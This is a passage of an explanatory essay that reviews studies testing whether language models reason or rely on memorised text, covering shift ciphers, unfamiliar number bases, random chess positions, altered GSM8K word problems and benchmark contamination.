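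A model asked directly for an answer has little chance to work step by step. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B decode ciphers by writing out one letter at a time. They found similar patterns in all three models and analysed GPT-4 in detail.

Their test words all had seven letters and two tokens, so differences in how the model splits up text couldn't explain the results. They used GPT-2, an older model, to sort the words into five groups by probability. The most likely group included "mariner" and "shrines", and the least likely included strings like "xcbrouw". They asked GPT-4, at temperature 0, to decode 100 words from each group at all 25 shifts, for a total of 12,500 attempts.

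GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts without written steps and averaged 32% with them. The team then gave it an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so that decoding meant subtracting the shift and wrapping around at 26. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at this. It could do the arithmetic, but it did not reliably apply an equivalent method to letters.

Plotting accuracy against the shift helps distinguish the possible explanations. A model that uses an exact method would be 100% accurate at every shift. A model that relies on memorised text would have high accuracy at the common shifts, above all 13, and low accuracy at the others. A bias towards likely text doesn't predict a particular shape for the curve, but it would make accuracy much higher for likely words than for unlikely ones.

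Slips, which Prabhakar and colleagues call "noisy reasoning", should become more frequent as the model has to count more places. If it can only count backwards, accuracy falls from shift 1 to shift 25. But going back 25 places is the same as going forward one. A model that takes the shorter route at shift $s$ has to count only $\min(s, 26-s)$ places, so its accuracy falls until shift 13 and then recovers. For example, if it counts each place correctly 99% of the time, it will decode a seven-letter word correctly 93% of the time at shift 1, 43% at shift 12, 40% at shift 13 and 93% at shift 25. Accuracy at shift 13 should therefore be the lowest if errors come from slips, and the highest if the model relies on memorisation.

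GPT-4's results showed all three patterns. Its accuracy fell as the shift grew towards 12, spiked at 13, and recovered at the largest shifts. It was much more accurate on likely words than on unlikely ones. At shift 13, its accuracy was 70% for the most likely group and 26% for the least likely.

To check that each influence was real, the team fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the chance $p$ of a correct answer from several factors at once:

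$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1 \log P_{\text{in}} + b_2 \log P_{\text{out}} + b_3 f_s + b_4 s + b_5 \min(s, 26-s)$$

Here $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ are the probabilities of the coded word and the correct answer, and $f_s$ is how often shift $s$ appears in C4. Every factor except the probability of the coded word had a statistically significant effect (p-value below $10^{-15}$). The fitted curve followed the main trends, including the recovery at large shifts.

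With 12,500 decodings, even a small effect can reach that level of significance, so the test doesn't show how much each factor matters. The evidence for memorisation also depends heavily on shift 13, because shifts 1 and 3 are easy as well as common.

"Noise" in this study means that mistakes varied between words and between letters, not between repeated answers, since GPT-4 answered each question only once, at temperature 0. Some mistakes followed a pattern. At shift 20, the correct move is 20 places back or 6 places forward, but GPT-4 often moved 6 places back, as if it had mixed up the two methods. Random sampling added more mistakes. In one comparison at shift 13, accuracy fell from 30% at temperature 0 to 0.33% at temperature 1, partly because one wrongly sampled letter makes a whole seven-letter word wrong.

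### When the answer departs from the steps

After decoding the letters one by one, the model has to join them into a word. If its steps give S, T, A and Z, the answer should be "staz", but a model biased towards likely text may write "stay". This is wrong if the coded word was "staz", but it happens to correct the answer if the Z was a decoding error. Prabhakar and colleagues counted how often GPT-4's steps and final answers were right for the most likely and least likely words.

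| 100 words in each row | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Steps wrong, answer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likely words, shift 4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| Unlikely words, shift 4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Likely words, shift 13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Unlikely words, shift 13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

At shift 13, GPT-4 got all the steps right for 16 of the likely words and 16 of the unlikely ones, but its final answers were right for 70 likely words and 26 unlikely ones. Its letter-by-letter decoding was therefore no better for likely words, and their whole advantage came from what GPT-4 did after writing the steps. At shift 4, it got all the steps right for 26 likely words and 21 unlikely ones, a far smaller gap than in its final answers, which were right for 53 and 8.

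The table also helps to separate slips from memorisation. The steps were more accurate at shift 4 than at shift 13, as expected from slips, but the final answers were more accurate at shift 13. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that at shift 13 GPT-4 could also go straight from the coded word to the answer, because it had seen so much text in that cipher. The results for unlikely words support this. At shift 13, GPT-4 got 19 of them right after making a mistake in the steps, compared with one at shift 4. A preference for likely text can't explain these correct answers, because the words were nonsense strings.

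The written steps still mattered. When the team had GPT-4 write a star in place of each decoded letter, accuracy fell to about what it was with no steps, even when they told the model to think of each letter without writing it down. Many of its answers were then words related to the prompt, such as "encryption" and "Javascript".

GPT-4's accuracy stayed about the same when the decoded letters in the prompt's worked example were replaced with random ones, or when the prompt described shift 13 but demonstrated shift 14. GPT-4 seems to have taken the format from the example and the decoding method from its training. It did need the decoded letters it wrote in its own response, even though its final answer often differed from them.

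### A model trained to reason

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether these effects persist in a model trained for reasoning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, they gave the September 2024 preview version of OpenAI's o1 some of the earlier tasks. In the cipher task, o1 decoded 47% of the least likely sentences and 92% of the most likely, compared with 13% and 51% for GPT-4. o1 was much better overall, but the gap between likely and unlikely answers had not narrowed.

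OpenAI did not show users o1's reasoning but did report how many tokens it used. In all four tasks that varied the answer's probability, o1 tended to use more tokens when the correct answer was unlikely.

The gap between common and rare tasks was harder to find. On five pairs of tasks, such as making a word from the first letters of a list of words or from the second letters, o1 scored about the same on the common and rare versions. Both versions may have been too easy for a difference to show, so the team made two of the pairs harder.

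When every word in a list began with "i", so that o1 had to compare later letters, it was substantially better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. On ciphers, o1 did equally well with shifts of 12 and 13 when the answer was a likely sentence, but better with 13 when the answer was less likely.

Even where accuracy was nearly equal, o1 sometimes used more tokens on the rare version of a task. It scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but used far more tokens for the second letters. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the bias towards likely text could enter as o1 writes its reasoning, or as it selects from several possible lines of reasoning. They could not tell which because the reasoning was hidden.

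GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, made an error much like GPT-4's with "owl". *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) includes an example in which GPT-4o decodes "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. The correct answer is "rakibo zlmqwe". The model's chain of reasoning was correct, but its final answer was "ranker zlmqwe", which replaces the first word with a similar English word. One example can't show how common this error is.

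The percentages for GPT-4 and o1 shouldn't be applied to the models of late 2026, which are far more capable. If a newer model decodes every sentence correctly, we can't tell from its accuracy whether the bias toward likely text is gone or just too weak to change the answer. Distinguishing the two would require harder items or a comparison of how much reasoning the model uses for each answer.

### Adding in base 9

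Unfamiliar number bases allow a similar test with arithmetic. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. In the base-9 sum 27 + 62, the right column is 7 + 2, which is nine, so it gives 0 and carries 1. The left column is then 2 + 6 + 1, which is also nine, so it gives 0 and carries 1, and the answer is 100. Converted to base 10, the two numbers are 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. Their sum is 81, which is 9 × 9, or 100 in base 9. A model that ignores the base will answer 89, which isn't a valid base-9 number because it contains a 9.

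In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and three other models 1,000 two-digit additions in each of five bases. In the unfamiliar bases they used only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer, so a model that added in base 10 would always be wrong. To check whether the models understood each base, they also asked for the number that comes after a given one, including cases that required carrying. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in per cent.

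| Base | Steps not requested | Steps requested | Steps requested, with 16 worked examples | Naming the next number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 named the next number in base 9 correctly 90% of the time but got only 39% of the sums right when asked to show its steps. Failure to understand the base can explain only a small part of that gap. That failure is harder to rule out for the weaker models. GPT-3.5 named the next number correctly only 56% of the time in base 11, so many of its wrong sums may come from misunderstanding the question.

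GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are the closest to base 10. It did so even though base 16 needs six extra digits, written as letters. Wu and colleagues take the result as a sign of something like memorisation, because performance depended on how common a base was, not how similar it was to base 10.

Base 16 had that advantage only on short sums. With four-digit numbers, GPT-4 scored 15% in base 9 and 9% in base 16. This suggests that familiarity with base 16 helped with short sums but didn't give the model a reliable method for longer ones.

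Accuracy in base 10 fell much more slowly, to 83% with four digits. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to memorisation too, but there are 81 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers, far more than a model is likely to have seen worked out. Accuracy would also fall slowly if the model were using a well-practised method.

With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 39% to 88%. Wu and colleagues emphasise that a gap remained and that the improvement was levelling off. But 16 examples can't teach a model addition from scratch, so GPT-4 must have already mostly learned a method for unfamiliar bases that it did not apply reliably when given only the question.

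A model can also solve an unfamiliar problem by turning it into a familiar one. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reproduces answers from reasoning models that had to add 66 and 50 in base 7. One answer converts the numbers to 48 and 35 in base 10, adds them to get 83, and converts back to get 146, which is correct. This method uses well-practised base-10 addition, but the conversions add steps where the model can make mistakes. A model that relies on it could therefore make more errors in rare bases even if it fully understands them.

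Wu and colleagues found the same pattern beyond arithmetic. Across 11 tasks, accuracy usually dropped when they changed the standard rules. GPT-4 correctly predicted what short programs would print 74% of the time under the normal rules of Python, but only 25% of the time when lists were numbered from 1 instead of 0, even though it answered 91% of simple questions about the new numbering correctly.

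### Unfamiliar chess positions

Chess has the same rules in every position, but some positions are far more familiar than others. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) used three sets of 500 positions in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*. Each familiar position had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. They made the intermediate positions by playing ten random moves for each side and kept only those missing from the database. They made the unfamiliar positions by placing both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

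Each model had to suggest the best move. The team used the chess program Stockfish to measure how much each move worsened the player's position, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). They capped the loss at 1,000 centipawns and scored illegal moves as a loss of 1,000.

In familiar chess positions, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost an average of 26 centipawns when its move was legal, about a quarter of the loss from random legal moves. In randomly arranged positions, the legal moves of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning were no better than random ones, and each model suggested illegal moves in at least 70% of the positions.

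In March 2026 the team added Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, both at their lowest reasoning settings. Claude's rate of illegal moves rose from 2.2% on familiar positions to 72% on random ones, and Gemini's rose from 0.2% to 52%. Claude's 72% is inflated because 200 of its answers on random positions hit a length limit, and the team counted an answer as illegal if it was cut off before giving a legal move. Without the cut-off answers, the rate was 54%.

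The random positions also differed from the familiar ones in how often the player to move was in check (54% compared with 0.4%). A player in check must deal with the threat to the king, so many otherwise legal moves are not allowed. Positions with the player in check accounted for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves in the random set, depending on the model. Among positions without check, illegal moves were still more common in the random set than in the intermediate one, but the difference was smaller. For GPT-4o, the rate was 33% in the intermediate set and 52% in the random set.

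Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence that models don't apply the rules consistently, because the rules never change. But the rules are harder to apply when the king is under attack, so the results support a weaker conclusion, that the models are worse at following the rules in unfamiliar positions and especially bad at noticing or answering a check.

Reasoning at a moderate setting cut GPT-5's average loss by 77% on familiar positions, 85% on intermediate ones and 65% on random ones. Random positions had the largest drop in centipawns, from about 850 to 299, but the smallest percentage drop, even though GPT-5 used about five times as many tokens on them as on familiar positions.

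Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. That is hard to reconcile with such a large improvement on positions that GPT-5 almost certainly never saw in training. With moderate reasoning, only 0.9% of its moves were illegal in random positions without a check, though 22% were illegal when there was one. GPT-5 could usually apply the rules to an unfamiliar position if it could reason before answering.

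### Harder tasks or less practice

The rare version of a task may also be harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base-9 sums have slightly more digits on average than base-10 ones, and random chess positions differ from openings in many ways. But greater difficulty can't explain all the results, because GPT-4 was far worse at shift 2 than at shift 13, even though shift 2 requires less counting.

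Sorting provides a good control for task difficulty. *Embers of Autoregression* estimated that alphabetical order is about 150 times more common in web text than reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 scored 80% on alphabetical sorting and 32% on reverse alphabetical sorting. For numbers, where ascending and descending order are about equally common, it scored 82% on ascending and 80% on descending. If sorting backwards were simply harder, accuracy should have dropped similarly with numbers.

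A more serious objection is that models may do worse in unfamiliar bases because they have had less practice with them. Most people would also be slower and less accurate in base 9, but that wouldn't show that they had only memorised base 10. Wu and colleagues expect that people could do the unfamiliar versions well with enough time, but they didn't test this.

Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which expert and novice chess players had to recognise a particular kind of check. Unfamiliar symbols for the pieces slowed the players down, but they still made errors less than 1% of the time. This task was much simpler than finding a legal move on a crowded random board, and Pleiss and colleagues had no human results for their own positions.

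For a language model, practice at a task is closely related to the task's frequency in the training text, so familiarity still matters under this objection. Poor performance on a rare task may, however, mean that the model has a general method but uses it less reliably. GPT-4's improvement with worked examples and GPT-5's improvement with reasoning both support this interpretation, while GPT-4's direct answers at shift 2 suggest that in some cases it had no usable method.

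The effect of the answer's probability is easier to interpret because the task stays the same. Likely answers such as "mariner" and unlikely ones such as "xcbrouw" have the same number of letters and tokens, and decoding them at shift 13 takes the same steps. GPT-4 did those steps equally well for both groups but gave far fewer correct final answers for the unlikely group. This is strong evidence that text probability affects accuracy, at least for GPT-4.

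A model can have a method for decoding a cipher and still be affected by how probable the answer is as text. Without a method, it would produce likely text with little connection to the code, like the Shakespeare that GPT-4 produced at shift 10. The probability of the answer wouldn't matter if the method were exact. A model that changes "owl" to "own" must have both a method good enough to decode nearly the whole sentence and a bias towards likely text strong enough to override that method on one letter.

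A majority vote won't help when the model's most common answer is a likelier word than the correct one. Decoding the cipher more precisely will help, even if the model's preference for likely text stays just as strong.

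## Word problems with the numbers changed

Ciphers and number bases test how familiar a task is, while school word problems can test how familiar one particular question is. Changing the numbers in a problem leaves the method the same, so a model that can apply the method should do about as well as before, provided the new arithmetic is no harder. A model that relies on having memorised the original question should do worse.

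Most of this work starts from GSM8K, which has 7,473 training questions and 1,319 test questions, all solvable with the four basic operations. It has been public since 2021, so the training text of any later model may contain copies of its questions.

### Fifty versions of each question

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of the test questions into templates for *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). One of the original questions describes 62 toys, made up of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, and asks how many bouncy balls there are. The template replaces the names and numbers with variables, gives each variable a range, and adds conditions, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number. The team drew 50 versions from each template and arranged them in 50 sets of 100, each containing one version of every question.

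The researchers gave the sets to 25 models, ranging from open models with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Each prompt included eight worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. The gap between a model's scores on its best and worst sets was over 12 percentage points for Google's Gemma2-9B and about 15 points for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini.

The team used greedy decoding for every model except the two o1 models, whose settings they couldn't control. Apart from small rounding effects, each model using greedy decoding had one fixed answer to each version, so its gaps come from question variation rather than random token choice.

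Most models also scored lower on the new versions than on the 100 originals. Scores stayed close to the original ones when the team changed only the names, but dropped more when it changed the numbers. The team also made harder versions by adding one or two clauses that affect the answer, and another version by adding a clause that doesn't. The table gives some of the results, in per cent.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
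| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. The paper drew wide attention, and others soon disputed its statistics.

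### How much spread to expect

Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov reanalysed the published scores in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025). They began with the gaps between sets. Suppose a model has the same chance $p$ of getting each question right, and its successes are independent. The number of right answers in a set of $N$ questions then follows a binomial distribution, with standard deviation

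$$\sqrt{N\,p\,(1-p)}.$$

For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard deviation of the score on a set of 100 questions is 4 percentage points. The best and worst scores from 50 independent sets are typically about 4.5 standard deviations apart, so the expected gap is about 18 points. The gaps that Apple found surprising were smaller than that.

They were smaller because questions differ in difficulty. If a model solves each template $t$ with probability $p_t$, the variance of its score is $\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)$, so templates it always or never solves add nothing. A model that always solves 60 templates and solves half the versions of the other 40 also averages 80%, but its standard deviation is only 3.2 points and its expected gap is about 14.

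The models were not sampling, so the "chance" in this calculation comes from the choice of numbers. The binomial model shows that the gaps are about the size to expect from the average score, but it doesn't explain why a model fails with some numbers and not others. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a person should get either every version of a school problem right or every version wrong, depending on whether they understand it, and by that standard even a binomial spread suggests that something is wrong with the models.

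The published figures support the claim that models answer versions of the same question inconsistently. Gemma2-9B's standard deviation across the 50 sets was 2.99 points, a variance of about 8.9. No template can add more than 0.25 to the variance, so Gemma2-9B must have got some versions right and others wrong on at least roughly a third of the templates. But a sound method with unreliable arithmetic would also produce mixed results.

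The versions with only the names changed are more informative, because the arithmetic is the same as in the original. Gemma2-9B got some of them wrong after getting the original right. Harder arithmetic can't explain those mistakes, but some could be slips at a step where two tokens are almost equally likely and a different name changes which one the model picks.

Apple also reported that the spread grew as clauses were added, and took this as a sign that pattern matching became harder. Ivanova and colleagues point out that a binomial spread grows automatically as accuracy falls towards 50%. This is mostly right, but it doesn't explain the hardest sets, where the standard deviations for Gemma2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini were 6.0 and 6.3 points. The largest possible binomial standard deviation with 100 independent questions is 5 points, so either those sets had fewer questions or something else added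 to the spread.

### Whether the scores fell

Apple's significance test for the fall in average scores treated each model's score on the original questions as exact. That score comes from a single set of 100 questions, so at 80% accuracy it has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Ivanova and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which allows for uncertainty in both scores, and found a significant change in only 4 of the 25 models. Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2 did worse on the new versions, and Llama3-8b did better.

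Two of those four results are doubtful. Apple's table gives Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version the same average and standard deviation on the new versions of the problems, though they scored 61% and 74% on the originals. Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version also have identical figures on the new versions. Different models are very unlikely to match so exactly, so the apparent rise for Llama3-8b and the apparent halving of Gemma-7b's score are probably copying errors.

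Most of the models scored lower, which could be meaningful even if few of the individual drops were significant. To check, Ivanova and colleagues tested the scores of seven models together, using one from each family because related models are likely to fail in similar ways. The p-value was 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest. They call this weak evidence that scores fell.

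A test with 100 original questions will usually miss a real fall of 5 points, so the lack of significance for most models doesn't show that their scores held up. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical model that gives each template its own level of difficulty, which is a better method because it compares versions of the same question. They found significant changes in 8 of the 20 models (Gemma-7b was not one of them), when chance alone would produce about one.

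They then varied the style of the worked examples in the prompt for those eight models. Two styles used reworded solutions, and two asked for a short Python program that a computer would run to get the answer. For five of the eight models, the change was no longer significant under any of the four styles. For Phi-2, it remained significant with both reworded styles but not with the programs, as one would expect if much of its trouble was with arithmetic.

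### Harder sums

The new versions may have had harder sums. The original toy question had 62 toys and 14 bouncy balls, but the template only allowed totals from 100 to 500 and between 85 and 200 bouncy balls, so it couldn't produce the original question.

Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models added numbers of various lengths correctly, and used the results to predict how the models would do on the toy question's three sums. They predicted that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three right 82.1% of the time with Apple's ranges and 86.6% of the time with ranges closer to the original. This predicted difference of 4.5 points is not far from the model's actual fall of 5.9 points across all the templates. For Llama3-8b-instruct the predicted difference was only 0.8 points. These predictions cover a single template, possibly an extreme one, so they show that larger numbers could explain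 part of the fall for some models, but not how much of it they did explain.

Mirzadeh and colleagues maintain that the numbers in their new versions stayed within the range that models can handle. These versions had more three-digit answers and fewer short ones, but Gemma2-9B and Phi-3-medium were almost perfect at adding and subtracting numbers of up to four digits. The team also checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's written working and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions.

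Even that small difference adds up over several steps. If an answer takes four sums and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting them all right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%. That would account for about 2 of the 8 points that Gemma2-9b-it lost. Apple seems to be right that arithmetic wasn't the main cause for this model, but wrong to treat its new numbers as equivalent to the originals. Długosz and colleagues found that the new versions had systematically larger numbers, and that half of the remaining statistically significant cases were no longer significant after allowing for number size.

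In *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) took 100 GSM8K questions with one- and two-digit numbers and wrote versions with new numbers at six levels. The first level kept the number of digits the same, and the sixth used numbers between 1 million and 10 million. When a model's final answer was wrong, GPT-4o rewrote the model's working as a program, and the team ran it to see whether correct arithmetic would have given the right answer. If so, they counted the mistake as one of arithmetic or copying, and otherwise as one of logic. They checked 200 of these classifications by hand and found that 197 were right.

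As expected, larger numbers caused many more arithmetic mistakes. Llama 3.2 3B made them in 2% of its answers at the first level and 69% at the sixth. Mistakes in logic also became more common in eight of the nine models, even though the logic doesn't depend on the size of the numbers. Gemma 2 2B's rate of logic mistakes rose from 24% to 39%, while GPT-4o's stayed at about 5%.

Four of the models then answered each question up to 48 times with random sampling. With one reply per question, Gemma 2 2B used correct logic on 74 of the 100 questions at the first level and 59 at the sixth. With 48 replies, it used correct logic at least once on 92 questions at the first level and 94 at the sixth. Lucky guesses can't explain much of this, because a wrong method will almost never give the right answer when the numbers have seven digits. The larger numbers made the model less likely to use a correct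 method, but it could still produce one for most questions.

Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, made a similar split for six models, with far more versions. For each of 250 GSM8K questions, they wrote 1,000 versions with numbers from 1 to 99 and 1,000 with numbers from 1 to 9,999. They used greedy decoding. Llama-3.1-70b scored 97% on the originals, 89% on the versions with numbers up to 99 and 52% on those with numbers up to 9,999. The next table shows the average rate of each kind of mistake as a percentage of all answers.

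| Kind of mistake | Original questions | Numbers from 1 to 99 | Numbers from 1 to 9,999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculation only | 3.3 | 17.9 | 44.8 |
| Reasoning | 9.9 | 14.1 | 19.2 |

Most of the drop in accuracy came from calculation errors, even when the new numbers were below 100. Reasoning mistakes also rose, but by much less. The versions with numbers below 100 were still harder than the originals, because about half of the numbers in GSM8K have a single digit and two numbers below 100 can have a four-digit product. Yang and colleagues also took their originals from GSM8K's training questions, which the models had quite possibly trained on, so the scores on the originals may be too high.

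### The same sum alone and in a problem

Models can often do a sum on its own but get it wrong inside a word problem. Shrestha and colleagues took every sum their models had got wrong at the two lowest levels and asked for it again without the surrounding problem. The models did significantly better. The researchers suggest that models mostly memorise arithmetic from standalone sums such as "36 × 6 =", and do worse when the same numbers appear in a sentence, for example as "36 apples".

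The result is weaker than it sounds, because the retest covered only sums the models had got wrong. Any change of wording gives a model another chance at those sums, so the score could only rise or stay the same. A fair comparison would also retest the sums the models got right in the word problems, since they might get some of those wrong when asked alone. Apple's figures for Gemma2-9B don't have this problem, and they show very high accuracy both for sums asked alone and for the equations in the model's working. Small models probably lose some accuracy when a sum is part of a word problem, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

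### A clause that changes nothing

The strongest result in the Apple paper concerns irrelevant details more than arithmetic. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Llama3-8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five and answered 185.

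Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from 85% to 18% when questions had a clause like this, the largest fall of any model tested. GPT-4o fell from 95% to 63% and o1-preview from 96% to 77%. The statistical objections don't apply here, because Ivanova and colleagues found a significant fall for every model, and their pooled tests gave the lowest p-value possible with seven models.

Both models subtracted five and then added up the kiwis correctly, so their mistake was choosing to subtract. Mirzadeh and colleagues think that the training text contained many problems in which a phrase like this does call for subtraction. They also saw models treat any mention of a discount as a reason to multiply. Another question gives the current prices of some school supplies and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The right total is $291, but o1-preview took off the 10% and answered $261.90.

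This looks like a wrong rule that models picked up from familiar text, though the mistake may be more reasonable than that suggests. In school problems nearly every number matters, so a pupil who expects to use them all will usually be right. A few of the altered questions are also unclear, though the kiwi question is less so. One of the unclear ones asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could reasonably think the donation should affect the answer.

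Apple put eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, without the irrelevant clause, so that the models could copy the correct steps. Some models that were weaker on the ordinary questions improved a lot, but several models barely improved. Mirzadeh and colleagues take this failure as evidence of a deep problem with reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion, because a good pattern matcher should do very well when given eight solved copies. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that models simply copy the closest solution, but it is consistent with a habit from training outweighing the examples in the prompt. Ivanova and colleagues suggest the simpler test of telling the model that some of the information may be irrelevant.

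### Alice's brothers and sisters

The numbers in a puzzle can be changed without making the sums harder if they are all very small. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) report on one such puzzle, which they first published in May 2024. It says how many brothers and sisters Alice has, and asks how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has M sisters, the answer is M + 1, because she is also her brother's sister. They wrote four versions with different numbers, none above 7, and collected at least 30 replies from each model to each version.

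GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. The pattern was similar whether the prompt asked for careful thinking, asked for an answer, or allowed only a number. Averaged over the versions, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models scored below 40%, and several never answered correctly.

The team repeated each version many times, so they could separate variation caused by random sampling from variation caused by changes to the question, which was not possible with Apple's design. GPT-4's accuracy averaged 48% across versions but depended heavily on the numbers in the question. On the versions with low accuracy, the most common answers were wrong, so a majority vote would not have helped.

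The team also kept the description of the family but asked instead how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original puzzle. Models that failed on the original did well on all three, with little difference between versions. They could evidently read the numbers, follow the family relations and add one.

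Unlucky sampling and weak arithmetic are therefore poor explanations for these mistakes. GPT-4 also doesn't seem to have lacked a method entirely, since it was nearly always right on one version, and Nezhurina and colleagues found correct reasoning behind the stronger models' right answers. Most likely, GPT-4 had a correct method, but the numbers affected whether it used it. Four versions are too few to show which features of the numbers mattered, and the team lists the lack of variety as a key limitation.

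Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the puzzle. It solved the puzzle almost every time, even with Bob in place of Alice, but did badly on a similar puzzle with both Alice and Bob, which the team had not yet made public. They suspect that the original puzzle was in Claude's training data. To test whether this could cause the same pattern, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original puzzle. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most of the original versions but stayed low on the puzzle with both Alice and Bob. This shows that leaked examples can produce the pattern, but not that they did so in Claude's case.

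### Test questions in the training text

Contamination, the presence of test questions in training text, can make a model look better at mathematics than it is. One way to detect it is to write new questions of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* with GSM1k, a set that matches GSM8K in style and difficulty. They kept it private so that it wouldn't end up in training data too.

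Xwin-Math-7B scored 52.9% on GSM8K and 42.8% on GSM1k. Phi-2 dropped from 56.9% to 49.5%, and Llama-2-70b only from 53.8% to 51.6%. Zhang and colleagues found signs of overfitting (doing better on the known test than on new questions like it) in some model families, including Mistral and Phi, and little or none in others. If GSM1k were just slightly harder, models of similar ability should all have lost about the same amount, so the differences between models are better evidence of contamination than the drop in scores.

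Another way to check for memorisation is to give a model the beginning of a test question and see whether it can produce the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tried this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) with MATH-500, a set of 500 hard maths problems. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, including the condition that 2 to the power of 24 is a perfect nth power, and then gave the right answer, 7. Given the same opening, Llama3.1-8B made up a different question.

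When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than both models, neither reproduced the rest of any problem. This is strong evidence that Qwen's training text contained MATH-500.

The test with cut-off problems is weaker evidence that Qwen had memorised the answers. Qwen answered 53.6% of these problems correctly, but a model that can reconstruct a question from memory can then solve it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen with reinforcement learning but gave rewards at random, which should teach it no mathematics. Qwen's MATH-500 score still rose noticeably, though Llama's did not. Part of Qwen's gain came from learning the expected answer format. When they repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic that Qwen could not have seen,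 only correct rewards brought a reliable gain. They conclude that the random rewards had made it easier for Qwen to retrieve answers it already remembered.

Contamination also appears in more recent small models. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reported MATH contamination scores of 46% for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct, compared with about 15% for an older baseline model. It also found signs of GSM8K in the training data, which disappeared in a version of GSM8K that kept the wording but redefined the arithmetic operators.

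Memorisation explains inflated scores on old questions better than it explains wrong answers to new ones. A model that can't rely on memory might get the new question wrong through a slip or because it has no method for solving it. Memory would be the direct cause if the model gave the old answer to the new question, such as 14 regardless of the number of bouncy balls. A fall in average accuracy doesn't show whether models are doing this.

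### Reasoning models

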